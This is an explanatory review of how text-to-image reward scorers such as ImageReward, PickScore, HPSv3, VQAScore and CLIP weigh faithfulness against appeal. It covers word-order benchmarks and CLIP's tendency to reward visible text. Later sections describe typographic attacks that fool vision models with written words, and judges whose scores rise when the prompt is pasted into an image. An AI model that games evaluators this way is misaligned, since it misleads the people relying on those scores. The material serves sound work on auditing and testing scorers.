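ImageReward does nearly as well as VQAScore, which was designed to measure faithfulness, while PickScore does slightly worse than plain CLIP similarity. The LAION predictor's low correlations suggest that attractive pictures in this collection were hardly more faithful than the others, so ImageReward's result probably isn't a by-product of its response to visual appeal.

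PickScore's low correlation doesn't prove that it favours appeal, because any influence on its scores unrelated to faithfulness would lower the correlation. For example, if Kasaei and colleagues pooled pictures made from different prompts, differences in PickScore's typical score between prompts would have this effect. Still, these results are better evidence than the ReNO table for the difference between ImageReward and PickScore, because they come from fixed pictures and human judgements.

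### Arena-T2I Hard

*Arena-T2I Hard*, a 2026 benchmark by Ban and colleagues, measures only faithfulness. Its 310 prompts come from visitors' requests to a public leaderboard between January and March 2026. The researchers chose long prompts, averaging about 430 words, with many requirements. Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the image.

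Some questions depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the checklist asks:

- Is there a cat?
- Is the cat red?
- Is there a chair?
- Is the chair blue?
- Is the cat sitting on the chair?

If there is no cat, the second and last questions automatically count as "no", so a picture of an empty blue chair scores 2 out of 5. Without this rule, a model might answer "yes" to the second question because of a red cushion in the picture, which would raise the score to 3.

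The checklist is fairly accurate but somewhat lenient. On 1,810 questions that a person had also answered, Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. But about 70% of the correct answers were "yes", and the two models recognized only 81% to 85% of the failures. Which model writes the questions matters less. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead, every generator scored lower, but none moved more than one rank.

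Ban and colleagues conclude from their leaderboard that popularity is a poor guide to faithfulness, which is somewhat too strong. Recraft V4 ranks 29th in public votes but fourth for faithfulness among the 11 generators they tested, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks 15th in votes but tenth of the 11 for faithfulness. However, the three most faithful generators are also the three most popular of the 11, and the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.64. The votes also cover ordinary requests, whereas the checklist scores for faithfulness come from unusually hard ones, so differences between the rankings don't directly show how voters weigh appeal against faithfulness.

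Based on how the scorers were built and trained, Ban and colleagues judge that PickScore tracks visual appeal far more than fine prompt detail, and that ImageReward puts more emphasis on alignment with the prompt. PickScore's raters gave an open-ended verdict, and its two separate networks handle combinations of requirements poorly. ImageReward's raters scored alignment explicitly. Kasaei and colleagues' correlations support this judgement, but Ban and colleagues' own training results do not. The table shows checklist scores on Arena-T2I Hard after training two generators with different rewards.

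| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Training with PickScore improved faithfulness more than training with ImageReward on both generators, possibly because the prompts were too long for ImageReward. The median training prompt has about 390 characters, or roughly 80 tokens, more than twice ImageReward's 35-token limit. Training with ImageReward may also have damaged the pictures. Human judges preferred the version of Stable Diffusion trained with PickScore and the checklist to the untrained version in 55.9% of votes, and to the ImageReward version in 95.5%. Because the ImageReward version lost so heavily, its checklist score is weak evidence of how ImageReward ranks ordinary pictures.

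HPSv3's effect also depends on the generator. It reduced faithfulness to the prompt on Stable Diffusion, but faithfulness rose slightly on FLUX.1-dev.

### Separate labels in HPSv3++

For HPSv3++, Ma and colleagues collected separate human judgements of faithfulness and aesthetics. They used Qwen-Image to generate six pictures for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six for following the prompt, then made a separate choice for aesthetic quality. After cleaning, the dataset, HPDv3++, has about 95,000 pairs for faithfulness and 117,000 for aesthetics. Because all six pictures come from one generator, differences in skill between generators can't create a correlation between the two properties.

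The labels don't completely separate visual appeal from faithfulness to the prompt. Annotators judging aesthetics also looked for broken anatomy and implausible physics, and unreadable lettering could count against a picture in both tasks. Data cleaning could also have affected the balance between the two properties. The team discarded a pair when HPSv3 and a vision-language model both disagreed with the annotators, which may have removed cases where the picture that followed the prompt poorly looked much better than the other.

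HPSv3++ learns from both faithfulness and aesthetic labels but returns one score, so the developers' choice of data influences how much weight the score gives to each quality. Suppose picture A follows the prompt better, picture B looks better, and the training data contain this pair once with each kind of label. The best fit is then an equal score for both pictures. With two aesthetic labels for every faithfulness label, the best fit would give B a 67% chance of winning. Ma and colleagues used 91,003 faithfulness pairs and 100,463 aesthetic pairs in the first stage of training, and only aesthetic pairs as labelled data in the second.

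The table gives the share of test pairs that each scorer ranked as the annotators did.

| Scorer | Following the prompt | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| HPSv3++ after the first stage | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| HPSv3++ | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The second stage improved accuracy on faithfulness by 8.3 points and on aesthetics by only 4.4, even though it added no faithfulness labels. The faithfulness gain may have come from training the scorer to rank pictures from different generators, where the more faithful picture is often the more attractive one.

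The last row doesn't show that HPSv3++ gives faithfulness more weight than appeal, because accuracy depends on how obvious the differences are. On MJ-Bench, another benchmark that tests the two separately, the order is reversed, with HPSv3++ reaching 69.8% on alignment and 98.7% on quality. To estimate the relative weight of the two, an auditor would need pairs of pictures in which one is more faithful and the other more appealing, plus people's overall choice between them. Annotators for HPDv3++ never made that overall choice.

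### Should the score be combined?

The main argument for a combined score is that people weigh both visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. Someone choosing one of four pictures for a birthday card might accept a missing balloon if the picture looks much better. A scorer trained on overall judgements, such as the rankings used to train ImageReward, can learn how much faithfulness a typical rater would give up for appeal, which a developer would otherwise have to guess. A combined score also provides the single ranking that best-of-n selection needs.

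Keeping separate scores for appeal and faithfulness still involves a trade-off, because training a generator on both requires a rule for combining them. If a preference score varies by 2 points among the candidates and a checklist score by 0.1, adding them gives the preference score 20 times the influence. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each reward to the same spread among pictures for the same prompt before adding them. With equal weights, one standard deviation of appeal then counts as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness, a trade-off that developers can see and change.

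A combined scorer lacks this visibility. Its weight is hidden in the training data and is the same for every user. A bicycle of the wrong colour may be acceptable on a poster but not in a repair manual. If half of the raters would exchange appeal for faithfulness at a rate of 2 and the other half at 0.5, a scorer that learns the average suits neither group. The fixed weight is especially unsuitable when users ask for an ugly picture, as *Position* argues. *AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the learned score with written rules that each have an explicit weight, so an auditor can at least inspect the balance.

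Votes for the better image overall may also contain too little information about individual requirements. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban and colleagues found that even their scorer, trained on millions of votes, was largely insensitive to requirements that seldom decide a vote, such as including every requested object. They kept it as one reward and added checklists for faithfulness and for unwanted additions. The resulting version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points with public voters, which means it won about 60% of comparisons with the original. Those voters judged the pictures as a whole, so more attention to faithfulness did not make the generator less popular, though the experiment changed several other things at once.

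The same system varies one of its weights with the prompt. A language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the system penalizes unwanted additions only for strict ones. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. For the remaining prompts, the system would either penalize additions the user had left room for or ignore ones the user didn't want.

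## Testing word order, attributes and relations

Whether an image matches a prompt depends on how the prompt's words combine. For example, a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere does not match "a red cube and a blue sphere", even though it contains the same shapes and colors. Many scorers barely respond to such errors because they treat a prompt almost as an unordered collection of words, which is known as the bag-of-words problem. Training on human preferences has done little to fix this. Scorers built on vision-language models miss fewer of these errors, although preference training seems to make them worse at detecting them.

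A scorer's failure to respond to word order, attributes or relations is not itself a bias, but it gives biases more influence. If a scorer can't tell which of two pictures has the right colours on the right objects, visual appeal or some other difference determines which one scores higher.

### Why swapped prompts get similar scores

Suppose a text vector has only four entries, which record whether the prompt mentions red, blue, a cube and a sphere. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" both become (1, 1, 1, 1). If the image network records the same four things, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere also becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). Its cosine similarity with either prompt is 1, so the score doesn't show which prompt matches the picture.

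CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, and its text network processes words in order, so the two prompts get different vectors. But CLIP's training rarely requires that difference to affect the similarity between a prompt and an image. CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from a batch of captions, and a caption's image from a batch of images. The other captions might describe a beach, a dog and a wedding, so recognizing a cube is enough to find the right one. The batch almost never includes another caption with the same words in a different order, so a network that ignores word order does almost as well in training.

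Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They shuffled the words of captions from the COCO and Flickr30k datasets and found that most models matched the scrambled captions to images nearly as well as the originals. They also fine-tuned CLIP with harder wrong answers, using captions with swapped words and images similar to the correct one. Its accuracy in choosing between a correct caption and one with a reversed relation rose from 63% to 81%.

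### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the first widely used test of this weakness, has 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. Four experts wrote pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and found a photograph for each caption. A model earns the text score on an example if, for both photographs, it scores the right caption higher than the wrong one. It earns the image score if, for both captions, it scores the right photograph higher than the wrong one. It earns the group score if it earns both the text and image scores.

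| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Best result from any model tested | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP scored slightly above chance at choosing captions and far below chance at choosing photographs. A model can score below chance because it gets no credit for choosing photographs when it gives the same photograph the higher score with both captions. This happens often if the two captions get nearly equal scores with each photograph, because any general difference between the photographs then outweighs the effect of word order.

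Models fail some Winoground examples for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text.

ARO, a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is much larger and more specific. It has 28,748 cases with swapped attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door", and 23,937 with reversed relations. Each case has one image and two captions, so chance is 50%. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the attribute cases, while BLIP, the base model of ImageReward, reached 88%. BLIP did much worse on relations, averaging 66% for spatial ones and 56% for verbs. CLIP averaged 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

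One of ARO's wrong captions is "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP preferred it to the correct caption with 81% probability, although anyone could reject it without seeing the picture. Hsieh and colleagues found that text-only models could solve some earlier tests by exploiting such clues. In 2023 they released SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are made by adding, replacing or swapping objects or attributes, and are fluent and plausible.

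Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) report in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that the smallest common version of CLIP chose the right SugarCrepe caption in 73% of additions, 80% of replacements and 62% of swaps. It did worst on swaps, as expected of a model that mostly ignores how words are arranged, because only swaps keep the same set of words.

### The information that the comparison loses

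Koishigarina and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's image and text vectors fail to record which colour belongs to which object, or whether that information is lost when CLIP compares the two vectors. They used rendered scenes of two coloured shapes. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to name its colour from either an image vector or a text vector, then tested it on combinations of colour and object absent from its training data. The classifiers were right 96% of the time with image vectors and 100% with text vectors. When CLIP compared the vectors to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time.

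The paper compares the classifiers with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. This baseline is too low, because a vector that recorded only which two colours were present would be enough for about 50% accuracy. The researchers also trained networks to recognize colours without linking them to objects, and classifiers reached 66% on these networks' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. CLIP's vectors still do better, but the margin is smaller than it is over the 12% baseline.

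Adding two entries to the earlier example shows how a comparison can lose information that both vectors contain. The fifth entry records the arrangement in the text, and the sixth records it in the image:

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Text vector | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Image vector | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) |

Each vector encodes the arrangement, but the cosine is 0.8 for every combination because the text's fifth entry and the image's sixth are always multiplied by zero. Moving the text's fifth entry to the sixth position raises the cosine to 1 for matching pairs and lowers it to 0.6 for mismatched pairs.

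Koishigarina and colleagues made a similar correction to CLIP by learning a matrix that transforms the text vector before the comparison, without changing either network. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on new rendered scenes, but only from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, which use real photographs. A fairly small change to CLIP can therefore recover some of the lost information. PickScore and HPSv2 adjust CLIP's networks much more extensively, so their training could have made such a change if it had helped predict the raters' choices.

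### What preference training improves

Preference training seems to help a scorer detect missing objects. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 pictures for each of 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt. For each prompt, the researchers measured how often a matching picture outscored a mismatched one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On 300 prompts that name two objects, the average was 0.785 for PickScore, 0.774 for ImageReward and 0.717 for CLIP. On 150 prompts about counting, it was 0.731 for PickScore, 0.657 for ImageReward and 0.595 for CLIP.

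The two-object set, however, consists of prompts such as "a cat and a dog", which means the same as "a dog and a cat", so a scorer that ignored word order could still get a perfect result.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, ran tests in which arrangement does matter. For each image, they gave the scorer a right and a wrong caption and counted how often the right one scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The What'sUp benchmark tests positions, such as whether one object is above another, and CV-Bench tests spatial relations and counting.

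| Scorer | SugarCrepe swaps | Winoground | CV-Bench relations | What'sUp | CV-Bench counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.9% | 55.4% | 53.5% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 64.9% | 54.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| ImageReward | 83.9% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPSv3 | 72.1% | 66.9% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 85.0% | 75.9% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 59.5% |
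| VQAScore | 86.1% | 72.9% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The Winoground column counts each choice separately, while the original text score requires the right choice for both photographs, so the figures cannot be compared directly. If the two choices were independent, CLIP's 55.4% would give a text score of about 31% (0.554²), close to the 30.8% that Thrush and colleagues reported. HPSv3's 66.9% would give about 45%, about half the crowd workers' result.

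PickScore and HPSv2 score close to chance on relations and positions, and lower than CLIP on swaps. Preference training therefore did not fix the bag-of-words problem. It may not be the cause of the lower swap scores, though, because the CLIP model in this comparison may not be the version they started from.

ImageReward handles swapped attributes much better than the others, but it handles relations no better. BLIP, its base model, shows roughly the same pattern on ARO, so ImageReward's strength with attributes probably comes more from BLIP than from the human ratings it was trained on.

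The human ratings from the previous section show a similar split between attributes and relations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlations by category for 12 metrics and 2,400 pictures. HPS is an earlier scorer in the HPSv2 family. DA Score and DSG break the prompt into questions and have another model answer them from the picture.

| Scorer | Colour | Texture | 2D position | 3D position | Counting |
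|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.535 | 0.369 | 0.315 | 0.223 |
| PickScore | 0.263 | 0.516 | 0.299 | 0.139 | 0.337 |
| HPS | 0.219 | 0.601 | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.471 |
| ImageReward | 0.580 | 0.734 | 0.394 | 0.401 | 0.484 |
| DA Score | 0.772 | 0.711 | 0.318 | 0.297 | 0.462 |
| DSG | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.328 | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.339 | 0.473 |

ImageReward's correlation with people's ratings is higher than CLIPScore's by 0.298 on colour but by only 0.025 on 2D position. With about 300 pictures per category, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the gap on 2D position is negligible. All three preference scorers correlate better with people's ratings of counting than CLIPScore does, which agrees with the per-prompt results of Kim and colleagues.

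Noise optimization gives a similar result for ImageReward. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei and colleagues optimized SD-Turbo's noise against one scorer at a time. Optimizing against ImageReward raised the benchmark's colour measure from 0.55 to 0.80 and its 2D-position measure from 0.17 to 0.20, while HPS raised them to 0.69 and 0.27. ImageReward therefore helped more with colour and HPS more with position, though gains on the two measures are not directly comparable because their ranges differ.

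### Preference training and vision-language models

HPSv3 does far better than the CLIP-based scorers on relations and positions but worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 averaged 76.5% accuracy across their eight tests, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 89.4%. They conclude that preference training eroded the abilities of HPSv3's base model. But they assume that base is Qwen2.5-VL, when it is the older Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two base models.

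Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's preference data raised its agreement with the raters from 55.3% to 66.3% but lowered its average on the eight tests from 85.4% to 78.4%. Accuracy fell the most on What'sUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%.

Part of the loss may come from how the model produces its score. The original model's score was the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture was a good image of the prompt, while the trained version used a new output layer. When Su and colleagues trained the "Yes" probability on the same preferences instead, the model retained much more of its visual understanding but agreed with the raters about 2 percentage points less often.

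This version may have forgotten less because its training limited how much it could learn. The training put the difference between two probabilities directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. Because that difference cannot exceed 1, the model could never predict that more than 73% of raters would choose the winner, even when the choice was clear.

Su and colleagues blame the preference data, in which the two pictures of a pair often differ in both appeal and correctness, so a scorer can predict many choices from appeal alone. If a training pair instead has one picture and two prompts, appeal is the same for both, and the scorer can improve only by measuring how well the picture matches each prompt. They added 37,444 such pairs to ImageReward's data, about 24% of the total. After training on this mix, Qwen3-2B averaged 85.3% on the eight tests, almost the same as before any preference training.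 It agreed with the raters as often as it did when trained without the extra pairs.

This supports the diagnosis, though the recovery was uneven. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 91.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on CV-Bench relations. The gain in choosing captions carried over modestly to choosing pictures. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, positions and counts, the new scorer picked the best of 50 SD-Turbo pictures for each prompt. Its picks were correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the next-best scorer.

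### How VQAScore handles arrangement

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to a question such as "Does this figure show a red cube and a blue sphere?" The model doesn't first condense each input into one vector, so it can connect "red" with the region that shows the cube before it answers. The model also has no preference training that could weaken this ability, which helps to explain why VQAScore does well on swaps and relations. However, VQAScore agrees with ImageReward's raters on only 56.8% of pairs, because it doesn't measure appeal.

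VQAScore still chooses the wrong caption for about one picture in five on CV-Bench relations and one in four on Winoground. It is particularly weak at counting. On CountBench, which tests numbers up to ten, it was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 82.6% for plain CLIP and 87.2% for HPSv3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questioned in nearly the same way, beat VQAScore on every test, so VQAScore's older model probably causes many of its errors, rather than the method. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on only 70.5% of CV-Bench's counting examples.

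Using several smaller questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a scorer of this kind can only detect the errors that its questions cover. DA Score, which uses questions about each object's attributes, correlates best with human ratings of colour but less well than CLIPScore with ratings of 2D position.

Kasaei and colleagues found that question-answering scorers also tend to give many pictures scores close to 1. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99 look almost equal, but the odds of "Yes" are about 32 to 1 for the first and 99 to 1 for the second. Averaging such scores will hide most of the difference between two good generators. UnifiedReward has a related problem when it rates one picture at a time, because its ratings are whole numbers, so many pictures tie.

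### A four-way test

Most of these tests keep the picture fixed and change the prompt, but in practice a scorer usually has to choose among pictures for one prompt. A preference scorer's values are not comparable across prompts, so it could fail these tests and still choose well among pictures. On SugarCrepe's additions, where the wrong caption mentions something extra, HPSv3 was right 79.9% of the time and ImageReward 96.1%. HPSv3 may have done worse simply because it gives higher scores to prompts with more content.

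An auditor can test both tasks by scoring both prompts with both pictures. The pictures should differ only in the arrangement. For colours, the auditor can render a scene twice with the colours exchanged. For left and right, mirroring a picture reverses the relation and leaves almost everything else the same, provided that it contains no text. These scores are invented:

| | "A red cube and a blue sphere" | "A blue cube and a red sphere" |
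|---|---|---|
| Picture A (red cube, blue sphere) | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Picture B (blue cube, red sphere) | 21.6 | 21.7 |

The right prompt wins for both pictures, so the scorer earns the text score. It doesn't earn the image score, because picture A wins with both prompts. Picture A's average lead of 0.6 points reflects a general preference for that picture. As in the bicycle example, averaging the correct picture's lead over both prompts removes this preference and leaves the effect of the arrangement:

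½ [(22.4 − 21.6) + (21.7 − 22.1)] = 0.2

On PickScore's scale, a 0.2-point lead for the correct picture predicts that 55% of raters would choose it if the two pictures were otherwise equally good. For the second prompt, the scorer predicts that 60% would choose the wrong picture.

Two extra prompts help interpret a small effect. "A blue sphere and a red cube" means the same as the first prompt, so any change in score shows how much the scorer responds to wording alone. "A green cube and a yellow sphere" names colours that neither picture contains, so if it scores no lower than the correct prompt, the scorer has a more basic problem than ignoring word order.

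Over many examples, the auditor should report the text, image and group scores separately, since their chance levels differ. The text and image scores each require two correct choices, and random scores would get each choice right half the time, so chance is 25% for both. For the group score, the two matching combinations must have the two highest of the four scores. Only one of the six possible top pairs meets this condition, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%. With 400 examples, random scores would usually produce a group score between 13% and 20%. A result well below that range, like CLIP's 8%, suggests that the scorer often gives one picture the higher score whatever the prompt, or one prompt the higher score whatever the picture. In that case, the share of examples with a positive arrangement effect is more informative, and its chance level is 50%.

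## Testing for visible text in the image

Printing "a dog on a beach" across a picture of an empty beach may raise the picture's score for that prompt, perhaps above that of a picture that shows the dog. Several studies have found that CLIP responds to written words in this way. It is reasonable to expect the same effect in PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward and VQAScore, but there appears to be no published test that adds words to fixed pictures and scores them with any of these models.

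### How captions taught CLIP to recognize words

When CLIP's training data pair a book cover with the book's title, CLIP can match the two by recognizing the printed letters, without identifying anything else on the cover.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common such pairs are in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions. They ran text-recognition software on every image and compared the words it found with the caption. About 55% of the images contained text, and 61% of those shared at least one word with their caption. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, but its own counts give 61%.) Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words appeared in the image with the same spelling, or about 30% if near matches are included. Including near matches allows for recognition errors, but it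 may also count different words that look alike.

CLIP itself may have made these pairs more common. LAION-2B excludes pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity below 0.28, and filtering with a model that rewards matching text will keep more pairs that have it. In CC12M, which was assembled without CLIP, 37% of images contained text and about 17% of caption words appeared in the image. This fits the explanation, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

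### What happens when the text is removed

Lin and colleagues then erased text from the images, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and scored the results against the original captions with OpenAI's CLIP. As a control, they erased areas with the same shape and position as the text in another image.

| Image | Average cosine with its caption |
|---|---|
| Contains no text | 0.322 |
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.336 |
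| Words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Placebo for shared words | 0.334 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Placebo for all text | 0.326 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the cosine by 0.035 more than the placebo did, so damage from the erasing explains little of the drop. Some images scored higher without their text, which suggests that words unrelated to the caption can lower the score.

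The average drop probably overstates the effect on ordinary images, because every pair had already passed the 0.28 cutoff with its text in place. The cutoff kept pairs that passed only because of matching text and excluded many pairs whose text lowered the score. Part of the drop is also legitimate, since the title on a book cover, for example, is part of what the picture shows.

In a second experiment, the researchers printed common words from the captions on blank backgrounds and compared each image with the word it showed. The average cosine similarity for OpenAI's CLIP was 0.317, almost the same as the 0.322 for text-free web images and their full captions. An image containing only the right word can therefore match a text about as well as a real photograph does.

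### Typographic attacks and differences between CLIP models

The same experiment gave a higher average cosine, 0.368, for a version of CLIP that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues conclude that this version is more biased towards text than OpenAI's. But cosines from different models are not on the same scale, and OpenAI's version was the more biased of the two in a test where the written word competes with a real object.

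These tests are called typographic attacks. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image network that respond to both visual content and written text. Researchers have since fooled many models by adding a misleading word to a picture. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object beside a sticky note that names something else, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". They made a second version of each photo with the word painted over in the note's colour, and a third with the word added back in a digital font. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so chance accuracy is 50%.

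| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 99.2% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 matches printed words to their text more strongly, but a written word misleads it less often. These results are compatible because a model can recognize words well and still give the object more weight. Testing a written word against an object is more relevant for an auditor, since a scorer usually ranks pictures that contain objects.

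Model size made no clear difference across the 99 CLIP-type models in the study. Larger notes had a stronger effect. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI image network, so the larger one probably does better because of its language model. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question did not help these vision-language models.

### Training on captions that repeat the text

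Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B to test whether repeated captions cause the bias. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of one image network trained on three million pairs at a time. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, so chance accuracy is 0.1%.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% |
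| Text in every image | 7.1% |
| Text in every image, but none of the caption's words | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 3.1% |
| All of the caption's words in the image | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it, in which case the models learned much less about what objects look like. The captions also got shorter as the share of repeated words rose, which may explain part of the decline. The models trained only on images with text were best at matching printed words to captions, which supports the claim that CLIP gets this ability from its training data.

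High CLIP scores were a poor indicator of useful training pairs. In one subset, erasing the text from the images lowered each pair's CLIP cosine similarity by at least 0.3. These pairs originally averaged 0.376, well above the collection's average, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

The team repeated the experiment with BLIP, the base model of ImageReward. Compared with training on a random sample, training only on images with text raised BLIP's accuracy on questions about written text from 15.4% to 19.1%, but its success at finding the right ordinary photograph for a caption fell from 48.9% to 42.9%.

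A CLIP model can work without much of this bias. The researchers removed images with detectable text from LAION-2B, kept about 107 million of the best remaining pairs, and trained a model on them. Its average cosine similarity for printed words was only 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, below the 63.3% of OpenAI's CLIP but above the 45.9% of a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from another collection.

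### Misleading comparisons between generators

The bias can change which generator appears better. *TikZero* (2025) compares models that draw scientific figures from captions. Some receive the caption as text and can copy its words into the figure. These had higher CLIPScores than the basic TikZero models, which can't copy so easily. The researchers then replaced every visible letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and scored the figures again. Most caption-copying models kept between 34% and 51% of their original scores, while most TikZero models kept between 61% and 78%. The closest competitor no longer scored higher than the basic TikZero models.

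Figures need labels, so copying is not always wrong in this setting. Figures made by people kept only 50.8% of their CLIPScore after the same change. Scrambled labels may also lower the score by adding nonsense to the picture, so the drop may not come entirely from losing the reward for matching words.

*Type-R* (2024), which describes a method for correcting misspelled text in generated images, offers weaker evidence. Images from two text-focused generators had CLIP scores of 34.4 and 34.7, while two sets of corrected images scored 33.0 and 33.1, although people rated the corrected images better on both design and match to the prompt. The researchers suspect that CLIP favoured the text-focused generators because they often put words on plain backgrounds. One set of corrected images contained the requested words more accurately than the images from either text-focused generator, so accurate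 text alone can't explain the higher scores.

### Do preference scorers inherit the effect?

PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, as Eyring and colleagues note. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the LAION-2B version of that model and two versions trained on other data. With a digital label in the picture, the LAION-2B version chose the written word over the real object slightly more than half the time. With handwritten labels, all three versions were right only 62% to 67% of the time.

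Preference training probably did little to weaken the effect. Raters presumably dislike a caption pasted across a picture, but a scorer learns to ignore matching words only if its training data includes pairs in which raters rejected the picture containing them. Such pairs were probably rare, because the older generators behind much of the data seldom produced legible text. Preference training also did little to fix CLIP's insensitivity to word order.

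Even a small remaining effect would matter. If erasing the matching words lowered the cosine by only a tenth of the 0.035 drop in the erasing experiment, a scorer that multiplies the cosine by 100 would still score the picture with the words 0.35 points higher. It would then predict that 59% of raters prefer that picture.

The LAION predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it can't give an image a higher score because words in the image match the prompt. It may still score images with lettering higher or lower in general. Its training data include LAION-Logos, a set of ratings collected to handle text in images.

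The closest evidence for scorers built on vision-language models comes from Hwang and colleagues, who used general models as judges. Besides brightening the pictures, they added text to them. The table averages their results over the five picture types.

| Judge | Original | Black border | "Reference Image" added | Whole prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
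| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 2.16 |

Adding the whole prompt to the image raised the average score in all 25 combinations of judge and picture type, while adding the phrase "Reference Image" raised it in only 12. The prompt's words had a clearly larger effect than a border did for GPT-4o, Qwen and LLaVA. The two effects were similar for GPT-4.1, and the border had a larger effect for GPT-4.1-mini, so for these two judges the rise may have little to do with reading the text. The prompts are also longer than "Reference Image", which makes the comparison between the two texts imperfect.

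HPSv3 is built on an older, smaller relative of the Qwen model in the table, and preference training may have changed how it treats text. VQAScore's vision-language model includes a CLIP image network, so it could have the same bias. These connections don't establish whether either reward model is biased, so both still need to be tested.

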